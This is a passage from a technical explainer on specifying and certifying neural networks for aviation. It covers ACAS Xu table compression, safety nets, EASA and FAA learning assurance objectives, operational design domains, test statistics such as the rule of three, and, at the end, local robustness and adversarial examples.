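The small networks reproduced one part of the table badly. After an alert, the table penalises "clear of conflict" if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. The penalty starts abruptly at that threshold, and a network of limited size fits sudden jumps poorly. Because Julian and colleagues knew the rule, they could remove the penalty from the training data, train the networks on the smoother scores, and add the penalty back to the networks' output with a short calculation. If a runway detector fits a similar jump poorly,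 its developers may not know that the jump exists.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The first set of small networks was clearly worse, at 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, and the final set was at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. The final set had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reversed the direction of its advice slightly more often than the table did.

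In one of these encounters the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. This counts as an error when the table is the reference, even though it improved collision avoidance. A network that always agrees with the table has Correctness, as the Overarching Properties define it, but Intent depends on whether the table itself is right, which is open to doubt. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found that several of the ten properties researchers had written for the networks do not hold for the tables. Either the tables or the properties are wrong, and comparing a network with the tables cannot show which.

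### Between the grid points

The table has 120 million entries, but it specifies behaviour only at the points of a grid. Real distances and angles seldom fall exactly on those points, so a complete specification also needs a rule for the situations in between.

Suppose that two neighbouring grid points differ only in the distance to the intruder, and that the table has these (invented) scores for two of the advisories:

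| Distance | Clear of conflict | Strong left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | −10 | −2 |
| 2,000 feet | 0 | −3 |

The table has no entry for 1,600 feet, so the system needs a rule for choosing an advisory there. One rule is to use the scores at the nearest grid point, 2,000 feet, where "clear of conflict" scores higher. Another is to interpolate by drawing a straight line between the two scores for each advisory. At 1,600 feet, "clear of conflict" then scores −4 and "strong left" scores −2.6, so the aircraft turns. The two rules agree at both grid points but disagree from 1,500 to about 1,727 feet, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

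Published accounts differ on which rule ACAS Xu uses. Julian and colleagues describe it as taking the nearest grid point, and so do Boniol and colleagues. But Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, write that the original table-based systems interpolate the scores. An engineer who has to show that a network matches "the table" would need to know which rule it uses, because the two rules define different reference functions.

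Once engineers have chosen a rule, the table and the rule together form a complete specification. Someone still has to validate the rule, but that is feasible here. For instance, the designers could test it on the grid points they removed when thinning the table, since they have already computed the scores there.

Interpolation makes sense for these inputs because they are physical quantities. An intruder at 1,500 feet is halfway between one at 1,000 and one at 2,000, and we can reasonably expect the right scores to lie in between too, except near jumps like the 4,000-foot penalty. Averaging the pixels of two runway photographs, however, produces a double exposure with two faint runways, which is not the view from any point between the two cameras.

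A network needs no separate rule, since it returns scores for any distance. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, mapped the advisories for various positions of the intruder. The table's regions looked choppy because of the nearest-point rule, while the network's had smooth edges. The 2018 paper says this smoothness is why the network outperformed the table in some cases. That may well be right, but the smooth edges come from training, and no requirement states where they should be.

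### Checking every grid point

An average error of 2% gives little information about where the errors are. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the small networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it was a turn. Some of this gap may come from comparing different versions of the system. The tables in this test have a total of about 450 million entries, against the 120 million that Julian and colleagues report, and they divide the time to loss of vertical separation into ten steps where the networks use nine. The pattern is still plausible. Most of the grid needs no turn, so a network can have a low average error while making many of its mistakes where a turn is needed.

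Because the grid is finite, developers can look for all the network's mistakes. A safety net is a list of the inputs at which the network disagrees with its reference, stored with the correct answers. In the version that Christensen and colleagues built, the developers train the network on every grid point and then run it on all of them. When its advisory differs from the table's, they add the point and the table's advisory to the list. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the list. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it issues the network's.

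There is no separate test set, because the grid contains every input that the network will ever receive. Overfitting therefore does no harm.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source stand-ins for the horizontal and vertical parts of ACAS X.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
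| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS. On an ordinary processor, the combined systems take 20 and 46 millionths of a second on average to produce an answer, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

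The combined system is right at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a poor network makes the list longer. The guarantee therefore comes from the exhaustive comparison, and the network only saves space.

It is not clear that this approach saves any memory here. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but that table is much bigger than the ones they compressed. A plain list of the correct advisories for their own grids, at one byte each, would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net in each case. They do expect more compact storage to reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The comparison might be better or worse for a full-sized system. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and they warn that a production version would have far more grid points and need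 a considerably larger safety net.

They also state that the guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between those points, the system's behaviour depends on the rounding. The original safety net, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), also covered the space between them. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divided the inputs into boxes with edges on the grid lines. For each box, the method used verification tools to try to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the safety net stored the table's entries for that box. The 2021 study needed 304,000 boxes even though it handled only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation and one pair of speeds.

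When the reference is a finite table, developers may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues stored each table as a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input in which identical branches are stored only once. Each diagram gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point and takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for the table.

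But the diagrams leave out the scores, and so do the final safety nets, whose networks learned only which advisory is best. ACAS Xu uses the scores when its sensors are uncertain. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 0 and "weak left" scores −1. In the second, they score −20 and −2. The best advisory is "clear of conflict" in the first and "weak left" in the second, so the advisories alone produce a tie. The average scores are −10 and −1.5, which clearly favour "weak left". Boniol and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with several intruders, where ACAS Xu also has to combine scores. The requirement "the network shall agree with the table" is therefore still ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the scores have to agree or only the advisories.

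### The circularity argument

Nobody has a table or an algorithm for finding runways in images, and arguably nobody who needs machine learning could ever have one for their task. People train a network because they cannot precisely define the right answer, but they would need that definition to verify the network on every image. If they had it, a programmer could turn it into a program that finds the right answer, and nobody would need to train a network. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*.

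ACAS Xu shows that a network can be useful even when a solution already exists. Its table gives the right advisory at every grid point but is too big for the aircraft. The argument still holds if it claims only that a complete specification would already be a solution, perhaps an impractical one. This weaker claim is still a problem for image tasks, because nobody has even an impractical solution for them.

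A more serious objection is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a moment. Perhaps engineers could write a checker for runway images without being able to write a detector.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends first on how many answers are possible. If a component only has to report whether an image contains a pedestrian, a program that can check the answer can also produce it, by trying "pedestrian" and answering "no pedestrian" if the checker rejects that. Checking is therefore no easier for yes-or-no questions. But if the component has to locate the four corners of a runway in an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, there are 10²⁴ ways to place the four points, and no computer could try them all. Here a checker could in principle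 be much simpler than a detector, but nobody can write down how it should establish that the four points enclose a runway and not a taxiway or a stretch of straight road.

The reply works better if the checker can use information that the network does not have. Surveyors can measure the positions of a runway's corners, and instruments on a test aircraft can record the aircraft's position and the camera's direction. Geometry then gives each corner's position in the image. In the simplest camera model, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre, where *f* is a constant of the camera. If *f* is 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres away is 30 pixels wide in the image. A requirement could be that each corner the network reports must lie within two pixels of its calculated position.

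This requirement is precise, and it covers every approach to a surveyed runway under the stated conditions. But it can't serve as a runway detector, because the calculation needs the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which the camera is supposed to help find. Engineers can therefore use that position to define the right answer, even if they can't define it in terms of pixels.

The requirement lets them test the network on as many instrumented flights as they can fly. They cannot verify the network on every image, because that would require a description of all the images an approach could produce, and, as Vidot and colleagues argue, nobody can give one. The circularity argument is therefore right about specifications that a computer can apply to every image using the image alone, but it is wrong if it means that "correct" has no precise definition.

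### Partial specifications for perception

Car makers have the same problem with pedestrians. Their main standard for the functional safety of electronics and software is ISO 26262, which was not designed for machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), they went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adapting each one for supervised learning and proposing new requirements where they found gaps. They wrote that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was still in its infancy. The circularity argument rules out only complete specifications, so such work can still produce useful partial ones.

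Engineers can easily write partial specifications for a pedestrian detector without knowing how to recognise a person. If the detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should find one in the mirror image too. If it reports a pedestrian's distance, that distance and the figure's height in the image should not imply a person four metres tall. At 30 images per second, someone running at 10 metres per second moves only a third of a metre between images, so a reported pedestrian should not jump across the road.

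A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every one of these requirements. It is like the sorting program that always returns an empty list. The requirements rule out absurd reports, but not the most dangerous failure, which is to report nothing when someone is there.

To require a detector to find pedestrians, engineers have to describe at least some images that contain one. They can use a graphics program to draw a person on a street, and they know the right output because they chose where to put the person. Drawing a person is much easier than recognising one, so a requirement to detect every figure that the program can draw within 50 metres is precise without being circular. However, it is only partial, because it doesn't cover images of real people. A detector could meet the requirement and still miss a pedestrian in a raincoat if the program never draws raincoats.

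### What "correct" means in hard cases

The survey method treats the runway's actual position as the right answer. Suppose that fog hides the far half of the runway. By the survey, the correct output still has four corners, two of them in the fog. A person labelling the image by hand might outline only the visible half, or might mark the image as unusable. All three labels are defensible, and the choice depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses the output. If the aircraft uses the corners to work out its position, an outline of the visible half is dangerous, because it looks like a complete but shorter runway. The surveyed corners would then be right, provided that the network can infer the far ones from the runway's converging edges. If a landing system needs to know how much clear runway the camera can see, the outline of the visible half is right.

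Engineers can settle this in a written requirement, but they also have to decide when the correct output becomes "no runway visible". If fog hides the whole runway, the surveyed corners are still where they were, but no network could find them from the image alone. Wherever the engineers set the limit, say at half the runway's length, someone has to measure how much of the runway each test image shows, and people will disagree about where the fog begins.

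Labellers disagree for several reasons, and "correct" means something different in each case. If three people look at a dark shape by the road, two may label it a pedestrian and one a post. There is a true answer, but the image doesn't reveal it. A majority vote would record "pedestrian" as if it were certain. A specification could accept either answer, or it could require "pedestrian" whenever any labeller suspects one, because missing a person is worse than braking for a post. Under the second rule, "pedestrian" would be correct even if the object were a post.

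If labellers disagree about whether a person riding a scooter is a pedestrian, they may all see the same thing and differ only about what the word "pedestrian" means. In that case, more votes or sharper images will not help. Someone has to define the word, and the definition then determines the correct label. This is ordinary requirements work, and developers can do it before anyone labels an image.

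When labellers' measurements differ slightly, the requirement needs a tolerance. Suppose three labellers place the corner of a runway at pixel columns 412, 414 and 417. If the reference is the middle value and the requirement allows an error of two pixels, any answer from 412 to 416 is acceptable, and the third labeller's answer fails. Either the tolerance is too tight for labels made by hand or that labeller was careless, and the developers need to find out which before they blame a network for the same error.

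The last case is a wrong label. An image shows a runway under snow but is labelled "no runway". If the labelled images are the specification, the network is correct when it repeats the mistake, even though the record fails Intent. Suppose that 100 labels in a test set of 10,000 are wrong in this way, and that the same labellers made the same mistake in the training set. A detector that has learned from them to ignore runways under snow scores 100%, while a perfect detector scores 99%.

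Strict requirements make this worse. If a requirement allows one miss in 100,000 images, a test on a million images should produce no more than ten misses. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the same test contains about a thousand wrong labels, which affect the score more than the network's own errors do. Developers can recheck every image where the network's output differs from the label. This would uncover all the labelling mistakes with the perfect detector, but none with the detector that ignores runways under snow, because its output matches every label.

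## What regulators ask for in place of complete requirements

Aviation authorities do not expect anyone to write a complete specification for a runway detector. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledged that a learned system's behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", the process that led from an aircraft function to code for the wheel brakes. EASA and the FAA instead require developers to state the conditions in which the network is meant to work, set standards for the data, limit how often the network may be wrong, and control how they train it. Engineers can write down and check all of these requirements, but it is less clear how much of the missing specification they replace.

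### Learning assurance

EASA's main guidance so far is a 283-page concept paper, whose Issue 02 came out in March 2024. EASA calls its contents a first set of usable objectives and not definitive guidance, but it can apply them to an individual certification project. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with one. (These levels describe how people and the system share the work. They are separate from design assurance levels A to E.)

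The central idea is learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a component developed from data. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition under which developers must show they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The machine learning constituent, meaning the trained model or models plus their data processing, must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also perform well on new inputs (generalisation) and keep working under small disturbances and adverse conditions (robustness).

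EASA divides this into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of them, and so do Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. These matter most for specification:

| Objective | What the developers have to do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operational design domain and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system |
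| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them |
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose measures of performance and check the model against them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the hardware and software used for training, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
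| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document every change made in moving the model to the aircraft's computer, and show that none of them degrades it |

The last objective matters because training computers are usually more powerful than avionics. Developers may round the weights to save memory, which can change an output. If two advisories score −2.01 and −2.04 on the training computer but both score −2.0 on the aircraft, some other part of the software decides which one the pilot hears.

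Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and checking the result, which makes a W. Developers must also document the whole process, so that an auditor can trace the model on the aircraft back to the training run and dataset that produced it. EASA calls this traceability, but unlike traceability in DO-178C, it doesn't show why a weight should have the value it has.

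The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the Statement of Concerns is drafting a similar standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft, developers first write requirements for the machine learning constituent and define its architecture. They then manage the data, design and train the model, validate the requirements and verify the results. After that, they follow the existing software and hardware standards, which remain unchanged.

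Validation in this draft still means making sure that the constituent's requirements are correct and complete, but "complete" can't mean here that they give the acceptable outputs for every input. They might cover the function, the domain, the data, the performance and everything else a reviewer would expect, and still not determine the right output for any new image.

### A domain for a collision-avoidance network

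The operational design domain is the part of the substitute most like an ordinary requirement. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wrote domains for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues used for their safety nets. They started with the operating conditions of the whole system, such as the type of airspace, and asked whether each condition mattered to the network and how it would appear in the network's inputs. VCAS, for example, uses the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes instead of the altitudes themselves. If each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system looks at most 60 seconds ahead, the largest difference that matters is 10,000 feet.

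Their domain for HCAS, which advises on turns, has 18 entries. These are some of them:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Aeroplane | Constant |
| Airspeed of each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots | Blank |
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 122,000 feet | Blank |
| Angle to the intruder | −180 to 180 degrees | Blank |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 seconds | Blank |
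| Own aircraft's turn rate capability | At least 3 degrees per second | Blank |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Constant |
| GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant |

A table like this is useful because engineers can see its assumptions and object to them. Taken literally, its reaction time of zero excludes every human pilot. Werner and colleagues chose zero to match earlier research, and they explain that a system that allows for the delay has to issue its advisories earlier. The table also permits a 600-knot range of speeds, but the HCAS tables that Christensen and colleagues compressed fix both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. A network trained only on those tables would have examples for just one speed in that range.

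Werner and colleagues compare their table with an earlier domain for ACAS Xu from MLEAP, a two-year research project on how developers could meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report. The MLEAP domain gives ranges for six quantities, and Werner and colleagues criticise it for omitting, among other things, the aircraft type, turning ability and units. The complaint about units is fair. Their own caption gives the speeds, which run up to 1,200, in feet per minute, but the fastest aircraft in the domain would then be flying at about 12 knots, so the figures only make sense in feet per second.

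The format gives each attribute its own range, so it permits every combination of values within those ranges. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot express conditions that link several attributes. Their system-level table therefore allows an aeroplane with an airspeed of zero at 66,000 feet. Including impossible encounters may be harmless if the developers train and test on them as well as on possible ones, but it makes the domain larger and harder to cover.

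An attribute that nobody listed is a bigger problem. In the system-level format, anything missing from the table is assumed not to affect the system, and developers have to validate that assumption later. EASA expects subject-matter experts to review the constituent's domain for correctness and completeness. For a collision-avoidance network, the experts have a good chance of finding every attribute, since physics and existing standards supply most of them. For a camera, they would have to think of every property of a scene that might alter the network's output, including ones that no human observer would notice. Experts would probably not have listed the surgical ink that misled the skin-lesion network.

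EASA requires a distribution for each parameter, because an estimate of how well a network generalises assumes that service inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Werner and colleagues left the last column, which gives these distributions, blank except for constants, and explain that developers can fill in the rest once they have collected the data. But EASA also wants the domain to guide which data developers select and collect. If developers copy the distributions from the data they collected, the data will match the domain whether or not they represent the airspace. Werner and colleagues report that EASA's guidance does not make clear whether developers may derive a domain from collected data.

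Even a perfect domain would define only *D*, the set of permitted inputs. Other requirements have to define *S*(*x*), the acceptable outputs for each input. For images, the domain does not fully define even *D*, because an entry such as "visibility between 1 and 5 kilometres" describes the weather at the airport, and countless different images are compatible with it.

### Covering the domain with data

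The FAA has approached the question from the other end. It has told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence about, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- Precision is how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- Behaviour is the output itself. It is intended for inputs inside the operational design domain and unintended for inputs outside it.
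- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model is in use.
- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input is disturbed.
- Data completeness means that the modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs, so that they define the intended behaviour.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics for each system, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

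The second and sixth items are the closest any authority has come to treating data as a specification. In the five-point problem, the function *g* fits all the examples but gives 5.5 at 0.5, where the right answer is 0.5. Read literally, the two items count this output as intended behaviour, because 0.5 lies inside the domain. A reviewer could still use the FAA's list to reject *g* for its large expected error or its high sensitivity. Its output rises by 5.5 between 0 and 0.5, so a limit of 2 units of output per unit of input would rule it out. On this reading, "unintended" applies only to behaviour on inputs outside the domain, whereas in conventional software assurance it covers any behaviour that no requirement accounts for. Engineers who use the word in different senses could agree that a network has no unintended behaviour and mean different things.

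Whether data completeness rules out *g* depends on what "cover" means. Five examples cover the interval if neighbours can be 1 apart, but not if they can be at most 0.1 apart. The right spacing depends on how quickly the correct output can change, which somebody has to know from a source other than the examples.

Covering the domain soon becomes impractical when it has more than one dimension. Suppose the developers of a runway detector describe an approach by ten conditions: visibility, cloud, rain, the sun's height and direction, the runway's surface, width and markings, and the distance and angle of approach. If they divide each condition into five bands, even this coarse division gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A million images would cover only about a tenth of them, even if no two images shared a combination.

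Developers can choose a definition of coverage that is easier to meet, such as at least one image in each band of each condition, but five images might be enough for that. The first could have the lowest band of every condition, the second the next lowest, and so on. All the foggy images might then show narrow runways at dawn, and nobody could tell whether the network's errors came from the fog, the narrow runways or the dawn light.

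A stronger rule would require every pair of bands from different conditions to appear together in at least one image. The 45 pairs of conditions have 25 combinations each, which makes 1,125 pairings, and a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all. Software testers use this method because many faults need only one or two conditions to coincide. Under this rule, fog would have to appear at other times of day as well as at dawn. The images could still miss a failure that needs fog, a low sun ahead and a wet runway. Covering every set of three conditions would raise the number of combinations to 15,000, and a developer has no code to inspect to find out how many conditions a network's failures depend on.

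Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy cloud with direct sun, and excluding them reduces the number a little. But one image per combination is very few. Of two photographs taken in the same fog, at the same distance and on the same kind of runway, one may show a parked lorry or a row of lights that the other doesn't, and the network may respond to that difference.

Complete data and representative data also differ. If one approach in a thousand has snow on the runway, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten images of snow, which is too few to learn much about the network's failures there. Developers who want completeness will collect more, say 5,000 of snow and 5,000 of everything else, and the set will no longer resemble service. They can correct for this when they calculate the overall failure rate:

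overall rate = 0.001 × rate in snow + 0.999 × rate elsewhere.

The correction works only if they know the figure of 0.001, which belongs in the distribution column that Werner and colleagues left blank.

MLEAP examined these problems of completeness and representativeness, along with generalisation and robustness. EASA describes these topics as central to making assurance practicable, but the work is unfinished. The objectives require developers to verify that their data are complete, yet there is no generally accepted measure of completeness for camera data.

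### What a performance target leaves open

The draft standard depends heavily on performance targets. SAE International and EUROCAE state in their presentation that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A target might be that no more than one image in 1,000 should produce an unacceptable output. If *P* is the distribution of inputs in service, this means

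Pr(*f*(*x*) is not in *S*(*x*)) ≤ *p*, for *x* drawn from *P*, with *p* = 0.001.

This requirement is precise, and it covers inputs the developers have never seen as well as the training examples. But it limits an average and does not fix the output for any particular input. In the earlier example, the network with a narrow spike between 0.5 and 0.501 is wrong on one part in 4,000 of the interval. If inputs are spread evenly, it easily meets the target, and so does a network with the same spike between 1.2 and 1.201. The target permits errors anywhere, provided that inputs rarely fall where the errors are.

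Engineers are used to hardware failure rates, which can mislead them about neural networks. A valve that sticks once in 1,000 operations sticks at unpredictable times, so two valves seldom stick together. But if a frozen network mistakes a taxiway for the runway at one airport when the sun is low, it will do so for every aircraft in the fleet that approaches there on a clear evening. Its failure rate depends entirely on how often aircraft encounter those conditions, and a second copy of the network would fail at the same moment as the first.

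For the same reason, the failure rate changes when the conditions change. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a detector fails on 1% of images with snow on the runway and on 0.001% of all others. If snow appears in 0.1% of images, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. If the same network is used by an airline in northern Norway, where snow appears in 5% of images, the rate is about 51 in 100,000. A target failure rate therefore needs to state the distribution of images it applies to.

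A low average failure rate can hide the fact that a detector never finds a runway in snow. Developers can partly address this by setting separate targets for different conditions, such as failing on no more than 1% of images in snow and no more than 1% in fog. Each target needs its own tests, however.

A target also has to match the way the aircraft uses the output. At 30 images per second, a network that fails on one image in 100,000 fails about once an hour. That may be harmless if the failures are isolated and later software discards a corner that jumps across the image for one frame. If the failures come in runs of several seconds, the same rate could be dangerous. EASA's objectives let applicants choose the measures of performance, so applicants have to make this judgement when they write the requirement.

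### How many tests a target needs

Once there is a target, some simple statistics show how much testing it takes. Suppose a network fails with probability *p* on each test and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers want to rule out values of *p* that would make such a clean record unlikely, and the usual choice for "unlikely" is 5%. The boundary is where

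(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a network passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at a rate of at most 3/*n*. This means that a network with a higher failure rate would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this network has a 95% chance of having a failure rate that low.

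Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developers would need about 474,000 tests for 10⁻⁵. If they retrain the network to fix the failure, the earlier tests no longer count, because they were run on a different network. The developers also need new images, because they have used the old ones to improve the network.

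By the same rule, showing a failure rate of at most 1% takes 300 tests. Showing this separately for each of the 9,765,625 combinations of conditions would take about 2.9 billion tests, nearly as many as a single overall target of 10⁻⁹ would require.

For large airliners, authorities commonly set numerical limits on how often a failure may occur per flight hour, depending on its severity. The table below applies the rule of three to those limits, treating each hour as one independent test.

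| Severity of failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Equivalent in continuous flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous (level B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A hundred test aircraft flying day and night could reach the first figure in about four months, but no fleet could reach the last one before approval. Simulation can run faster than real time, but the developers must show that the network fails as often on simulated images as on real ones, which is hard to show for failures they have never observed.

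Engineers do not test conventional software to 10⁻⁹ either. The limits apply to failures of aircraft functions, and engineers do not assign a failure rate to software errors. At level A, they rely on rigorous development, with validated requirements, traceability and coverage analysis. These activities work poorly on a trained network, so the safety argument for a network has to depend more on statistical testing than the argument for the brakes did. At the higher levels, statistical testing cannot provide enough evidence.

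The calculation also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. It assumes that the tests are independent, but tests taken from video seldom are. Suppose that 300,000 images come from 100 approaches, each filmed for 100 seconds. If the network's failures depend mainly on the airport and the weather, neighbouring images succeed or fail together, and the developers effectively have about 100 tests. The bound is then nearer 3% than 0.001%. The tests must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and the developers must know the right answer in each. Developers can make the tests more independent by flying at more airports and making more flights. It is harder to guard against the distribution changing after approval because the aircraft flies new routes or a supplier changes the camera.

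EASA's objective LM-04, on generalisation, asks developers to quantify how far performance on the data they have will carry over to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. A standard piece of theory shows why the analysis alone seldom gives enough. For a network that the developers have fixed before they look at the test set, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by at most

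√(ln 20 / 2*n*)

with 95% confidence. With 10,000 test images, that is about 1.2 percentage points. The formula allows for any number of observed failures, which is why it is much looser than the rule of three when there are none.

The formula doesn't apply to the training examples, because the algorithm chose the network for doing well on them. A bound based on training performance has to hold for every network the algorithm might have chosen. If there are *M* of these, the simplest version is

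√((ln *M* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

The anti-skid network has 13 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁴¹⁶ possible networks, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 12 percentage points. One of the small ACAS Xu networks has about 11,000 parameters, for which the same formula and number of examples give a bound of about 350 percentage points. This is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion examples. More refined theories give much better figures for some networks, but a held-out test set is still simpler and usually provides stronger evidence.

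### Present limits and the first approved method

Authorities have so far kept machine learning away from the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine learning constituents contain no items at level A or B. The learning must also be supervised and finished before the network enters service. The draft of ED-324 has the same restriction on learning, and developers cannot use the standard if the functional hazard assessment gives a level higher than C.

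SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted methods. Neither explanation relies on calculations about testing, but the cap is sensibly placed, because level C is roughly the highest level at which a determined manufacturer could gather enough statistical evidence. Applicants cannot avoid the cap by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because the authorities expect the full rigour of whatever level the network has been assigned.

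The FAA's first approved method is for Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a level D function. The FAA deals with novel questions through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree how a particular project will comply with existing rules. Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture and operational design domain, how the company had collected and prepared the data, the training procedure with its tools and settings, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance. The approved issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment.

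The white paper contained much the same kinds of evidence that EASA's objectives call for, so the two authorities may differ less in practice than in their documents. But Recommended Cruise Level is a favourable case, because the applicant could check the network against an existing algorithm and the pilot can ignore the network's advice. The approval shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but not what the FAA would accept for a runway detector, which has no such algorithm to imitate.

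The authorities also disagree about which evidence should count most. The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers make a model instead of on the finished model. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support the FAA's view by showing that a well-controlled process does not guarantee a particular network. But tests of a finished network can miss rare failures, and an auditor who examines the process might find their cause, such as a labeller who marked every snowy runway as "no runway". Formal methods can add evidence about the finished model that doesn't depend on sampling, but they need written properties to check.

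The joint committee has not yet published ED-324. In August 2025, after receiving about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, it was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate document of use cases, which would show developers how to apply the standard, has a target of June 2027. The first issue leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score instead of labelled examples, but the committee plans to cover it later.

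EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and refers to the draft of ED-324, so delays to the standard affect the rules too. During EASA's AI conference in September 2026, AVweb reported that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

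EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Reviewers can read the rules in symbolic AI, but reinforcement learning has no labelled examples, so a reviewer who wants to know the right output in a given situation can consult only the scoring rule.

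## Local robustness: extending each example to its surroundings

A labelled example fixes the correct output at one input. Engineers can extend it by requiring the same output for every nearby input. For instance, if one pixel in a picture of an aircraft becomes slightly darker, a detector should still report an aircraft. This requirement is called local robustness, and most attempts to prove something about a neural network have concerned it. Researchers became interested in it because small changes to an image, often too small to see, can completely change a network's output. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

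### Distance, radius and tolerance

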